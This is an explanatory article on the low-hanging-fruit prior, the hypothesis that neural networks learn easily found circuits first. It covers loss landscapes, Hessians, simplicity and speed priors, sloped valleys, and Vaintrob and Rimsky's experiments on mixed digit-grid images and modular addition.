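# The low-hanging-fruit prior: why neural networks tend to learn easy features before hard ones

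## What does it mean for a network to prefer one solution over another?

The low-hanging-fruit prior is the hypothesis that a neural network learns its solution piece by piece, at each stage adding whatever reduces the error most easily. The finished network would therefore resemble a collection of easily learned parts more than the simplest solution to the whole problem. Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky named the hypothesis in August 2023 in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an online essay with experiments on small networks. They were arguing against a view common among people who work on AI safety, that training leads to the simplest solution that fits the data.

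### Training as descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*, ranging from thousands in small networks to billions in large language models. The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training data, and training is a search for weights that make it small. Nearly every modern network is trained with some form of *gradient descent*, which calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight grew a little, then shifts every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

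The smallest possible network has one weight $w$ and outputs $wx$ for an input $x$. We can train it on one example, input 2 with correct output 6, starting from $w = 1$. At first the network outputs 2, so the squared-error loss is $L = (wx-6)^2 = 16$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2(wx-6)x = -16$, which is negative, so increasing $w$ slightly reduces the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the weight. At a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is $1 + 0.05 \times 16 = 1.8$, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss drops from 16 to 5.76. Gradient descent then repeats this step from the new weight.

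Real data sets hold millions of examples, and computing the slope over all of them at every step would take too much computation. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. Suppose the toy data had a second example, input 1 with correct answer 4. Its slope at $w=1$ is −6, so the average over both examples is −11 and the exact step would be 0.55. SGD with one example per batch moves the weight by 0.8 or 0.3, depending on which example it draws. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, write the SGD step as the true slope plus a random error that averages to zero and whose variance is inversely proportional to batch size. Apart from that error, the rule uses only the slope at the current weights, so where training ends up depends heavily on the shape of the loss around those weights.

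### The loss landscape

The *loss landscape* is the loss plotted as height over the space of all possible weights. With two weights, it can be drawn as a map. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so that its output is $abx$. If it is trained to output 1 for the input 1, the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. This is zero wherever $ab=1$, for example at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼). These points lie on a curve that forms the floor of a *valley*, a long channel of low loss. A mirror-image valley lies where both weights are negative. A *basin* is the region around a low place from which descent leads down to it.

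At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, but the loss is 1. This point is a *saddle* because the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. Training that starts near a saddle barely moves at first, and this long flat stretch is called a *plateau*. From (0.01, 0.01), at a learning rate of 0.05, the loss takes more than forty steps to halve, then about fifteen more to fall below 0.01.

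The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes these shapes numerically by measuring how the slope changes from place to place. Its eigenvectors are directions on the map, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each one. An eigenvalue is positive where the ground curves upward, negative where it curves downward, and near zero where it hardly curves. At the toy saddle, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. At (1, 1), on the valley floor, they are 4 and 0, because the walls rise steeply across the valley and the ground is level along it. At (2, ½), they are 8.5 and 0.

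The points (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute the same function, but gradient descent can settle at one and not at the other. Zhou and colleagues show that steps near a minimum shrink only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. A learning rate of 0.3 is therefore stable only where the curvature is below about 6.7. Training can settle at (1, 1), but around (2, ½) each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. "Preference" means only that training ends at one of the two settings even though the data do not distinguish them.

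Intuition from maps is misleading when a network has millions of weights. On a map, the natural worry is getting stuck in a poor local minimum, a pit with rising ground on every side. In a million dimensions, a pit requires the loss to curve upward in a million directions at once, which would almost never happen if each direction were equally likely to curve up or down. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the real obstacle is saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, because the high-loss plateaus around them slow learning and can be mistaken for minima. But as Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, the theory behind this argument borrows assumptions from the physics of disordered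 magnets that nobody has verified for practical networks, and the cleanest proofs that poor minima are absent concern simplified cases such as linear networks.

Measurements of trained networks are more solid, and they repeatedly show a few large Hessian eigenvalues and a great many near zero. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 64 units, with about 4,600 weights, to remember three bits. The curvature was concentrated in roughly 23 effective directions. Almost any other small change to the weights barely affected the network's output.

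Curved paths of low loss connect the solutions of independent training runs, even where loss is high along the straight line between them. *AMUSE* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, compares this landscape to a river valley, with steep walls in a few directions and a flatter floor along which most of the useful progress happens. The landscape around the weights also changes during training. Zhou and colleagues found that language models with 93 and 170 million weights moved from sharply curved regions to flatter ones early on, the opposite of what earlier work had seen in small networks.

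### Features and circuits

It is hard to describe what a network has learned in terms of individual weights, so researchers use larger units such as features. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can detect and use for its answer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. These are neurons that respond to a curved edge with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. As the picture rotates, one neuron stops responding and its neighbour starts.

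A *circuit* is a part of a network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation. For example, a circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights connect a car unit to earlier units for wheels and windows, so that the car unit responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

Both notions are rougher than these examples suggest. InceptionV1 also contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Their study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. One circuit goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut to the same answer operates alongside it, so a network can hold more than one solution to a problem at a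 time.

### Why the data do not settle the matter

A network learning addition modulo 113 (clock arithmetic with 113 hours) has 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and its training data might contain 30 percent of them. It can fit those pairs with a lookup table spread over its weights. It can also place the numbers on a circle and add angles, which gives the right answer for every pair, including those absent from training. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay arguing that networks find compact algorithms, points out that the two solutions fit the training data equally well, so something besides the data must favour one of them. An enormous number of other functions also fit the training data perfectly, because each of the roughly 8,900 missing pairs could receive any of 113 answers, and every combination of those answers is a different function.

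Networks that give the same answers can work differently inside. Huang and colleagues walked their trained memory network through weight space along the flat directions, correcting it whenever its outputs began to drift. The original network stored its memories as eight fixed internal states. After one such walk, it instead stored each memory as a region within which its state kept moving, and its accuracy was still above 99.9 percent. Other walks produced networks that passed the same test but were less robust to disturbances, or whose memories drifted over long waits.

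A learner's *prior*, or *inductive bias*, is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence. A neural network's prior is implicit in its architecture, random starting weights and training procedure, and researchers disagree about which solutions it favours.

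### Three candidate priors

The classic candidate is simplicity, as the mathematician Ray Solomonoff defined it in the 1960s. Every hypothesis is a computer program $p$ with weight $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts out about a thousand times as probable. The Solomonoff prior of a string is the sum of these weights over all programs that print it (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016, *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*). No algorithm can compute that sum exactly. Networks are also not programs on a tape, so a "simplicity prior" for networks is partly an analogy. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an essay on how training might produce deceptive AI, measures simplicity by the number of states in a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) that does what the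 network does. By that measure, the angle rule for modular addition should be much simpler than a table with thousands of entries.

Speed is another candidate, but the literature uses the term "speed prior" for two different things. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 penalises running time. In the variant that Filan and colleagues propose, a program $p$ that is $|p|$ bits long and takes $t$ steps gets the weight $2^{-|p|}/t$, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of length. This penalty is mild, since a program that runs a thousand times longer than another can make up for it by being ten bits shorter. Vaintrob and Rimsky therefore regard this version as very close to the Solomonoff prior, except for programs with astronomical running times. Other writers measure speed by *depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait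 for the one before. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. Done one after another, the additions form a chain 1,023 long, but adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, shortens the chain to 10. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey, covers both families and notes that "the fastest algorithm" has no meaning until one fixes the model of computation.

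Speed alone is also an odd reason to prefer a solution. *Musings on the Speed Prior* observes that a strong enough penalty on running time favours a lookup table that memorises everything. And an ordinary network sends every input through the same number of layers, so two settings of its weights take equally long to run. They can still differ in depth if one does its useful work in only a few layers.

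The low-hanging-fruit prior favours solutions that training can build greedily, in steps that are each easy to find and immediately lower the loss. It ranks solutions by the route that leads to them, whereas length, running time and depth are properties of the finished program and can be compared without knowing how it was found. The prior therefore ranks a sprawling collection of rules of thumb, each slightly useful by itself, above a compact algorithm that does nothing useful until its last part is in place. A preference for short programs would reverse that ranking.

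### Order, omission and the final solution

People arguing about "simplicity bias" often conflate claims that need separate evidence. Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of cars from photographs of dogs, and nine in ten of the car photographs have a dealer's logo in the corner. The logo is easier to learn than wheels or snouts. One possible claim, about order, is that the network learns the logo before the wheels. Another, about omission, is that it learns the logo and never learns the wheels. A third is that the finished network, taken as a whole, has a short description compared with other solutions that fit the photographs.

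Any of these claims can hold without the others. If the network learns the logo on the first day and the wheels on the second, the claim about order holds but the claim about omission doesn't. If it then adds two hundred more easy cues until it fits every photograph, it has still learned from easy to hard, but the resulting solution is far from short. A network can also reach a simple solution without starting from one. In modular addition, it can memorise for a long time before it switches to a compact rule, a late change known as *grokking*.

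Checking the order in which a network learns solutions requires records of the network at many points during training. Checking whether it has left one out requires test photographs in which the logo is absent or misleading, such as cars without it and dogs with it. Checking whether the final solution is simple requires some measure of the whole function. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues study which functions an architecture favours before it has seen any data, but this does not settle the order of learning. The low-hanging-fruit prior is mainly a claim about order. It implies that the final solution is not, in general, the simplest one. It does not predict omission either, since Vaintrob and Rimsky expect a network to learn several solutions to the same task, at least partly, when they are about equally hard to find.

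## What is the low-hanging-fruit prior?

The usual argument for a simplicity prior is that simple solutions take up large regions of the loss landscape, so training is likely to end in one. A simple solution constrains few of a network's weights, and the others can vary without raising the loss much. In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, Vaintrob and Rimsky object that SGD follows the local slope at each step rather than sampling points from the landscape at random, so the size of a distant region does not affect the step.

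Under the low-hanging-fruit prior, training is a greedy search. The weights move toward whichever circuit lowers the loss most easily from where they are. Once that circuit works, the weights are in a valley, where some relationships between weights must hold to keep the loss low but many other weights can still change. The search continues inside this valley until it meets another circuit's valley, then continues where the two overlap.

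Once the network that tells cars from dogs has learned to detect the dealer's logo, any step that damages the logo detector raises the loss, so later steps tend to repair it. A step toward detecting wheels lowers the loss on cars without the logo, so later steps build on it. Some compact rule might handle every photograph by itself, but if learning half of that rule doesn't lower the loss, gradient descent has no slope to follow toward it. Refining the working strategy is easier than starting over, even when starting over would give a simpler result.

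The authors think a network that is running out of spare weights may overwrite old circuits to make room for better ones. But in small models, and in models whose training stopped before the loss settled, they saw most large circuits survive to the end of training.

### Two small circuits against one larger one

Vaintrob and Rimsky's essay gives a numerical example. One algorithm consists of two circuits, each of which needs 10 parameters set correctly and lowers the loss by itself. Another algorithm reaches the same loss with only 15 parameters, but doesn't lower the loss until all 15 are correct. A simplicity prior favours the second algorithm because it uses fewer parameters, but Vaintrob and Rimsky expect training to find the first.

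To see why, suppose that each parameter is one bit and that the learner guesses at random. A 10-bit circuit has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings, so finding the first one takes 1,024 tries on average. The learner keeps it and needs another 1,024 tries for the second, or 2,048 in all. The 15-bit circuit takes $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ tries, sixteen times as many. Solomonoff's weighting, by contrast, would make the 15-bit solution 32 times as probable as the 20-bit solution made of the two smaller circuits.

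In general, a solution made of pieces with $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_m$ bits costs

$$2^{k_1} + 2^{k_2} + \dots + 2^{k_m}$$

tries, while an indivisible solution of $K$ bits costs $2^K$. More pieces are cheap and bigger pieces are expensive. Thirty-two circuits of 10 bits each, 320 bits in total, cost exactly as much as the single circuit of 15. But if one of the two original circuits grows from 10 bits to 15, the total jumps to 33,792 and the advantage is gone, because the largest piece accounts for nearly all the cost. The two priors also agree sometimes. An indivisible solution of 10 bits or fewer is both shorter and cheaper to find than the pair.

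Mitchell, Holland and Forrest ran a search of almost exactly this kind in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, thirty years before the essay. The goal was a string of 64 ones. A string scored 8 points for each complete block of eight ones and nothing for an incomplete block. A simple program flipped one random bit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell. It found the full string after 6,179 tries on average, whereas guessing all 64 bits at once would take about $2^{64}$ tries, or 18 billion billion.

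The sum above would predict only $8 \times 2^8 = 2{,}048$ tries. It is too low mainly because the program goes on testing flips inside blocks it has already finished, and has to reject every one. Finding a single block takes 301.2 tries, and a formula that allows for the waste gives

$$301.2 \times 8 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 6{,}549,$$

which is close to what the program needed.

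### What the arithmetic assumes

The example works only if each circuit lowers the loss as soon as the learner finds it. If neither 10-bit circuit helped without the other, the learner would have to guess all 20 bits together, which takes about a million tries, and it would find the compact alternative much sooner. So the low-hanging-fruit prior depends on the task as well as the learner, and some tasks have no piece that helps on its own.

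The learner also has to keep what it finds. Mitchell and colleagues designed their problem to suit a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of strings, copies the high scorers and recombines them. But the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 tries, ten times as many as the bit-flipping program. When a string with a finished block spread through the population, the zeros in its other blocks spread too and slowed the search for the remaining blocks.

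Neural networks can lose pieces too. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained networks on arithmetic data in which some of the answers were wrong. They used *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights. The networks first reached high accuracy on both training and test data, then unlearned the wrong answers they had memorised. With 10 percent of the answers wrong, training accuracy would drop suddenly from 100 to 90 percent. A circuit that lowered the loss when it formed can therefore disappear later if another part of the training, such as regularisation, works against it.

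The weakest assumption is that the network learns by guessing. Gradient descent follows a slope, which can help even when the loss shows no progress. Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) with *sparse parity*, a task that seems solvable only by guessing. The input is a row of $n$ numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the numbers at $k$ hidden positions. A learner that multiplies the numbers at all but one of those positions still does no better than chance.

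None of a million runs finished almost at once, as a few would have by luck if SGD were searching at random. The time a run took also depended mostly on its starting weights and very little on which batches it drew, which is hard to reconcile with a random search. Barak and colleagues explain that the gradient contains a weak signal about the right positions from the beginning, and SGD gradually amplifies it while the loss stays flat.

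We therefore can't infer anything about real training from the sixteen-to-one figure. The qualitative point holds up better. On small parity problems, the number of training steps grew roughly like $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$, so it rose steeply with $k$, the number of positions the network had to find together. The number of steps depended mainly on the size of this indivisible part, and much less on the total number of weights in the network. Vaintrob and Rimsky warn that counting parameters is too crude even for a single circuit, since the shape of the loss landscape around it also affects how easily training finds it.

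### What the prior predicts

If the argument is right, a trained network should look like a collection of shallow circuits and rules of thumb whose outputs are added together. The authors compare such a network to an easily distracted child picking up small pieces of information, rather than a scientist working out an elegant theory.

They also expect redundancy, meaning that when a task has two solutions of comparable difficulty, the network should learn both, at least in part. A simplicity prior would favor learning only one, because a second makes the description longer and isn't needed. But a greedy learner can keep learning the second, because it still lowers the loss as long as the first makes mistakes or gives low-confidence predictions. They report this redundancy in an image task they built to test for it.

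A third expectation is that networks will tend to favour modularity and parallel computation over depth, though the authors deny that this limits what networks can eventually do. Once a network has a set of parallel circuits, a new circuit can take their outputs as its inputs. If the new circuit improves the answers straight away, it is also low-hanging fruit, and repeating the process can produce a highly sequential program.

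A network learning to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones can lower its loss immediately by detecting the word "good". A circuit that reverses the verdict for "not good" becomes useful only once that detector exists. A third circuit can then correct the cases that the second gets wrong, such as "not only good but moving". The chain of circuits gets longer, but each circuit lowers the loss as soon as it forms.

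The low-hanging-fruit prior differs here from a speed prior based on depth, though the authors consider the two similar because both favour parallel programs. A depth prior penalises the review classifier for the length of its whole chain, even though training can build that chain link by link. It barely penalises sparse parity, because a network can compute a product of four numbers in few steps by multiplying two pairs and then multiplying the results. But neither pair is useful alone, so greedy training has no useful first step to learn.

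Evan Hubinger, who mentored the project, had come close to this idea in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He considered trained models that search internally for algorithms, and argued that a fast search will find the most "reachable" algorithm, which may not be the one that runs fastest. He expected reachable algorithms to be simple. In the example with 10, 10 and 15 parameters, the reachable algorithm is the longer one.

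### Why it is not yet a formal prior

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, which assigns a number to every program, the low-hanging-fruit prior assigns no numbers, so two people who accept it can still disagree about which of two solutions it favours. In a Discord conversation later copied into the essay's comments, a reader asked how to build sequential learning into an actual prior. Vaintrob answered that the authors had not worked out an explicit complexity measure, but suggested, as a very loose approximation, adapting a penalty from *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) to Turing machines or logic circuits.

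That penalty comes from a training method inspired by the brain, where long connections between neurons cost energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark give every artificial neuron a position on a plane and add a charge to the loss for each connection, equal to its length times the size of its weight:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_{\text{connections}} \text{length} \times |\text{weight}|$$

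Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a similar penalty applies to each neuron's bias. Neurons that work together end up close together, and the network tends to break up into visible modules. One network trained this way to add modulo 59 ended with three modules side by side. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, so the network was combining partial information from all three rather than relying on redundant copies. This result is poor evidence for what ordinary SGD does, because the penalty was designed to produce modules.

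The reader objected that the penalty mostly concerns how neurons are laid out within a layer. It would encourage a network to learn a collection of features, but it would not capture how features build on earlier ones, or that a change is kept only if it improves the loss at the time. The reader suggested using some smoothness condition summed over all the paths SGD could take, but nobody in the exchange turned this into a formula. The objection seems right, and it applies to any penalty computed from the finished weights alone, because two networks can receive the same penalty even if only one of them could be reached through steps that each improved the loss.

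A precise measure does exist for a narrower problem. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study targets that depend on a few of $d$ inputs, without the network knowing which. They write the target as a sum of products and define its *leap* as the largest number of new inputs that any one term brings in, when the terms come in the best possible order. Consider two targets:

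$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

Each term in the sum adds one input to those already found, so the sum's leap is 1. For the single product, SGD has to find all four inputs at once, so the leap is 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs on the order of $d$ steps when the leap is 1 or 2, and $d^{\,\text{leap}-1}$ when it is larger. With 100 inputs, the sum would take about a hundred steps and the product about a million, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. The sum takes far fewer steps to learn even though its formula is longer, and the largest leap dominates the number of steps, just as the largest piece dominated in the guessing example.

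They proved a version of this for two-layer networks, one class of targets and a modified form of SGD. The leap also ranks tasks by difficulty, whereas the low-hanging-fruit prior is supposed to rank different solutions to the same task, so the leap does not fill the gap. In January 2026, Zach Furman, who had commented on a draft of the 2023 essay, still argued in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that formalisation was valuable, and described the related hypothesis presented there as far from finished.

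### Earlier versions of the idea

Vaintrob and Rimsky say the idea is not new. The idea that search builds a solution from parts that are each useful on their own goes back at least to John Holland's 1975 building-block hypothesis about genetic algorithms. For gradient descent, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1995 result by Sjöberg and Ljung that training a linear model reaches solutions with small weights first. It also cites the old practice of stopping training early, which works because training reaches the simpler model first.

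Arpit and colleagues extended this to deep networks in their own experiments. They replaced some of the labels in two standard image collections with random ones, which a network could fit only by memorising them. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as it memorised the random labels. In another test, they trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts. With real images, the network consistently got the same examples right or wrong from one start to the next. When they replaced the images with random noise, all the examples were about equally hard. The easy patterns are therefore a property of the data, and different runs find the same ones.

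The closest forerunner is *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019). They conjectured that SGD first learns simpler components of its final classifier and retains them while it learns more complex ones. To test this, they measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. In one task, the network had to say whether an image belonged to the first five or the last five of ten categories. When the network matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80 percent of the information that the network's answers carried about the correct ones. A classifier that was equally accurate but made its errors at random would have accounted for 31 percent. The network kept this linear part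 even when training continued until it fitted every example.

Nakkiran and colleagues left open why this happens, and admitted that the right measure of complexity was unclear and might depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. They describe a series of whole classifiers, each more complex than the last. In their 2023 essay, Vaintrob and Rimsky do not supply the missing measure, but they describe pieces instead of whole classifiers, ordered by how easily each piece lowers the loss when training reaches it. A very simple piece, such as the circuit for "not good", can therefore be learned late if it only becomes useful once another piece is in place. Vaintrob and Rimsky complained that people working on AI safety did not sufficiently appreciate how much this differs from a preference for the simplest solution.

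## What are sloped valleys, and what did the original experiments find?

Greedy learning needs a slope that leads from one circuit to the next. In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, Vaintrob and Rimsky studied small networks that had two ways to solve the same task. Breaking one of the two circuits raised the loss, although they had expected no change because the other circuit would still give the right answers. They concluded that the loss landscape around the finished networks looked like several channels, each sloping down toward a shared low point.

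### Flat and sloped valleys

A function of two variables shows why the slope matters. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any network:

$$L(x,y) = x^2y^2 + e\,(x^2+y^2)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ measure how far circuits A and B, respectively, are from working, so each circuit works when its variable is 0. The value of $e$ sets how much loss remains when only one circuit works.

With $e=0$ the loss is just $x^2y^2$, which is zero along both axes, so one working circuit is as good as two. *Gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the two variables at the rates

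$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2xy^2, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2x^2y.$$

So $x^2$ and $y^2$ shrink at the same speed, $4x^2y^2$, and the difference $x^2-y^2$ never changes. At the starting point (2, 1) the difference is 3, so the point must come to rest where $y=0$ and $x^2=3$, at about (1.73, 0). Circuit B works there and circuit A doesn't, but training stops because both slopes are zero. Training reaches the origin, where both circuits work, only from starting points where $x$ and $y$ are equal in size, and then the two circuits improve at the same rate. In flat valleys, therefore, a network either learns one circuit and stops or learns both together, but never learns one after the other.

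With $e=0.01$ the valleys slope, and the rates become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2x(y^2+0.01), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y(x^2+0.01).$$

| Time | Position in the flat valley ($e=0$) | Position in the sloped valley ($e=0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (1.73, 0.00) | (1.70, 0.00) |
| 35 | (1.73, 0.00) | (0.86, 0.00) |
| 70 | (1.73, 0.00) | (0.43, 0.00) |
| 105 | (1.73, 0.00) | (0.21, 0.00) |

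The point again drops to the valley floor almost at once, and the loss falls from 4.05 to 0.03 in the first time unit. On the floor $y$ is nearly zero, so $dx/dt=-0.02x$ and $x$ halves every 35 time units, whereas $y$ halved about every tenth of a unit on the way down. The network learns circuit B first and then, much more slowly, circuit A. The second stage would look like a plateau on a loss curve, even though this function has no saddle to cause one.

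Vaintrob and Rimsky argue that SGD would get stuck in a flat valley after learning one circuit. That holds for gradient flow, but the noise in SGD makes it less certain. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) analyses a valley with one steep and one slow direction and adds random kicks to the motion. When the fast bouncing between the walls is averaged out, the effective landscape along the floor depends on the steepness of the walls as well as the height of the floor. Moving a given distance up the walls' sides raises the loss more where they are steep, so the kicks tend to push the weights toward gentler stretches. In $x^2y^2$ the walls get gentler toward the origin, so noise could move training along a level floor. This push disappears if the noise vanishes along with the loss.

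### Why the valleys merge near the minimum

Close to the origin, the loss in the sloped example is shaped almost like a round bowl, and the two valleys are hard to tell apart. The curvature at the origin is $2e$ in every direction. On a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, the loss is $er^2$ on the valley floors, which lie along the axes, and $er^2 + r^4/4$ on the ridges, which lie along the diagonals. With $e=0.01$, the ridge is about a hundred times as high as the floor at $r=2$, twice as high at $r=0.2$, and only 6 percent higher at $r=0.05$.

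Vaintrob and Rimsky saw something similar in their trained networks. Near the minimum, a quadratic bowl described the loss well and the directions belonging to the two circuits did not stand out. Farther away, each circuit had its own channel, and any step at right angles to the line back to the minimum raised the loss. The example differs in that its valleys fade gradually toward the origin, whereas they describe a transition at which the channels stop being local minima and open into a common basin.

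The example also shows why networks that solve a task in different ways can look disconnected. On the straight line from (1.73, 0) to (0, 1.73), the loss rises from 0.03 to about 0.58 at the midpoint, but along the route through the origin it never exceeds 0.03. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Dold, Kobialka and colleagues, 2025) summarises consistent findings from real networks, where two networks tend to rely on dissimilar mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them.

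### Digits mixed with patterns

The first experiment, described most fully in the companion essay *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, used images with two clues to the same answer. One clue was a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 greyscale images. For the other, the authors generated random 6×6 black-and-white grids, gave each a random label from 0 to 9 and enlarged it to the size of the digits. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a grid with the same label, so a network could get the answer by reading the digit or by memorising the grids' labels.

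They designed the two tasks to be about equally hard, each with an effective dimension of around 100. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in weight space that matter for the task.

A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, was trained only on the mixed images and classified about 95 percent of them correctly. It also scored above 50 percent on digits alone and on grids alone, where guessing would give 10 percent, so it had learned both methods at least in part. The authors add that it learned them at comparable rates and that the digit-reading part seemed more stable.

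The exact scores on the separate sets are harder to interpret. A digit without a grid looks different from every image the network was trained on, so the fall from 95 percent may be partly due to unfamiliar images and not only to an unfinished circuit.

The authors consider this redundancy inconsistent with both a simplicity prior and a speed prior. They compare it with dog-breed classifiers, which learn to detect both snouts and ears even though a perfect detector for either would be enough. But real detectors make mistakes, and a second detector can correct some of the first one's errors. Even under a strong simplicity prior, a network can learn a longer solution if it makes fewer errors. The redundancy would be stronger evidence against a simplicity prior if the network had learned a second circuit when the first already classified every image correctly.

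### Disabling one circuit

To map the landscape, the authors looked for a change in the weights that would break one circuit and spare the other. First they trained the network further, until it was highly accurate on digits alone and grids alone as well as on the mixed images. Then they computed a separate Hessian for each pure set. The top eigenvectors of the digit Hessian are the weight changes that damage digit reading fastest, and those of the grid Hessian do the same for the grids. They combined the two as follows:

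$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^{\mathsf T}V)\,v$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights and $t$ is its size. The vector $v$ is a top eigenvector for the circuit they want to disable, and the rows of $V$ are the top eigenvectors for the circuit they want to keep. The formula subtracts $V^{\mathsf T}Vv$, the part of $v$ that would also damage the circuit they want to keep.

Suppose there are only two weights, the circuit to keep depends on the first, and $v=(0.6, 0.8)$. The formula removes the 0.6 and leaves $(0, 0.8)$, a change that harms only the other circuit. If $v$ were $(1, 0)$, nothing would be left, because both circuits would depend on the same weight. So the method can work only if the circuits use at least partly different directions in weight space.

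As the authors moved the weights along such a direction, the protected circuit's loss hardly changed while the other circuit's loss rose. The loss on the mixed images stayed about ten times lower than the disabled circuit's loss, but it was well above zero, so the surviving circuit could not fully replace the pair.

Vaintrob and Rimsky explain this with a toy calculation. Imagine that each circuit knows the answer for 90 percent of images and guesses among ten labels on the rest. Its accuracy is 91 percent, because a tenth of the guesses are right. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A guess among ten labels costs $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and a certain, correct answer costs nothing. One circuit alone therefore has an average loss of

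$$0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23.$$

If the two circuits find different images hard, independently of each other, both have to guess on only 1 percent of images. When a network adds up the two circuits' scores for each label, a circuit that is guessing favours no label and the other one decides. The combined loss is then

$$0.01 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.023,$$

a tenth of what one circuit achieves. The same numbers give a tenfold gap for the steering result. A fully disabled circuit guesses on every image, at a cost of 2.3, while the mixed-image loss with the other circuit still working is 0.23.

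The valley slopes because the two clues are not fully redundant. If each circuit has to guess on a fraction $h$ of images, adding the second lowers the loss by $h(1-h)\ln 10$. That is 0.21 when $h$ is 10 percent, but only 0.0023 when $h$ is 0.1 percent, so the valley floor becomes nearly level as the first circuit approaches perfect accuracy. Some experiments with redundant features suggest that networks then leave the second feature unlearned, though the loss calculation alone doesn't show this.

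The steering directions were also steeper than the word "valley" might suggest. Near the minimum, the curvature along them was in the range of the ten or so largest Hessian eigenvalues. They didn't match individual eigenvectors, and looked more like random directions with fairly high curvature. So a network that loses one of its two circuits is not moving along the flat directions, where weights can change with little effect on the loss.

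### Pairs and triples in modular addition

The second experiment tracked circuits as they formed during training, in a reproduced version of a network that Neel Nanda had used to study modular addition. The network adds angles on several circles of numbers. Each circle has a frequency, the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on winds around it before returning to 0.

The circuits did form in sequence, but often two or three appeared at once or very close together. The authors concede that this complicates their account. They argue that a purely greedy search would find circuits one at a time, at random moments following a *Poisson process*, in which each arrival is independent of the earlier ones. Two circuits would then be unlikely to appear so close together.

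But Poisson processes produce more close pairs than one might expect. If circuits arrive 1,000 steps apart on average, the next one has a 9.5 percent chance of arriving within 100 steps of the last. With five circuits and four gaps, the chance of at least one gap that short is about one in three. Whether the observed pairs are surprising depends on how many runs contained them and how close together the circuits in each pair arrived. The authors had not done that analysis.

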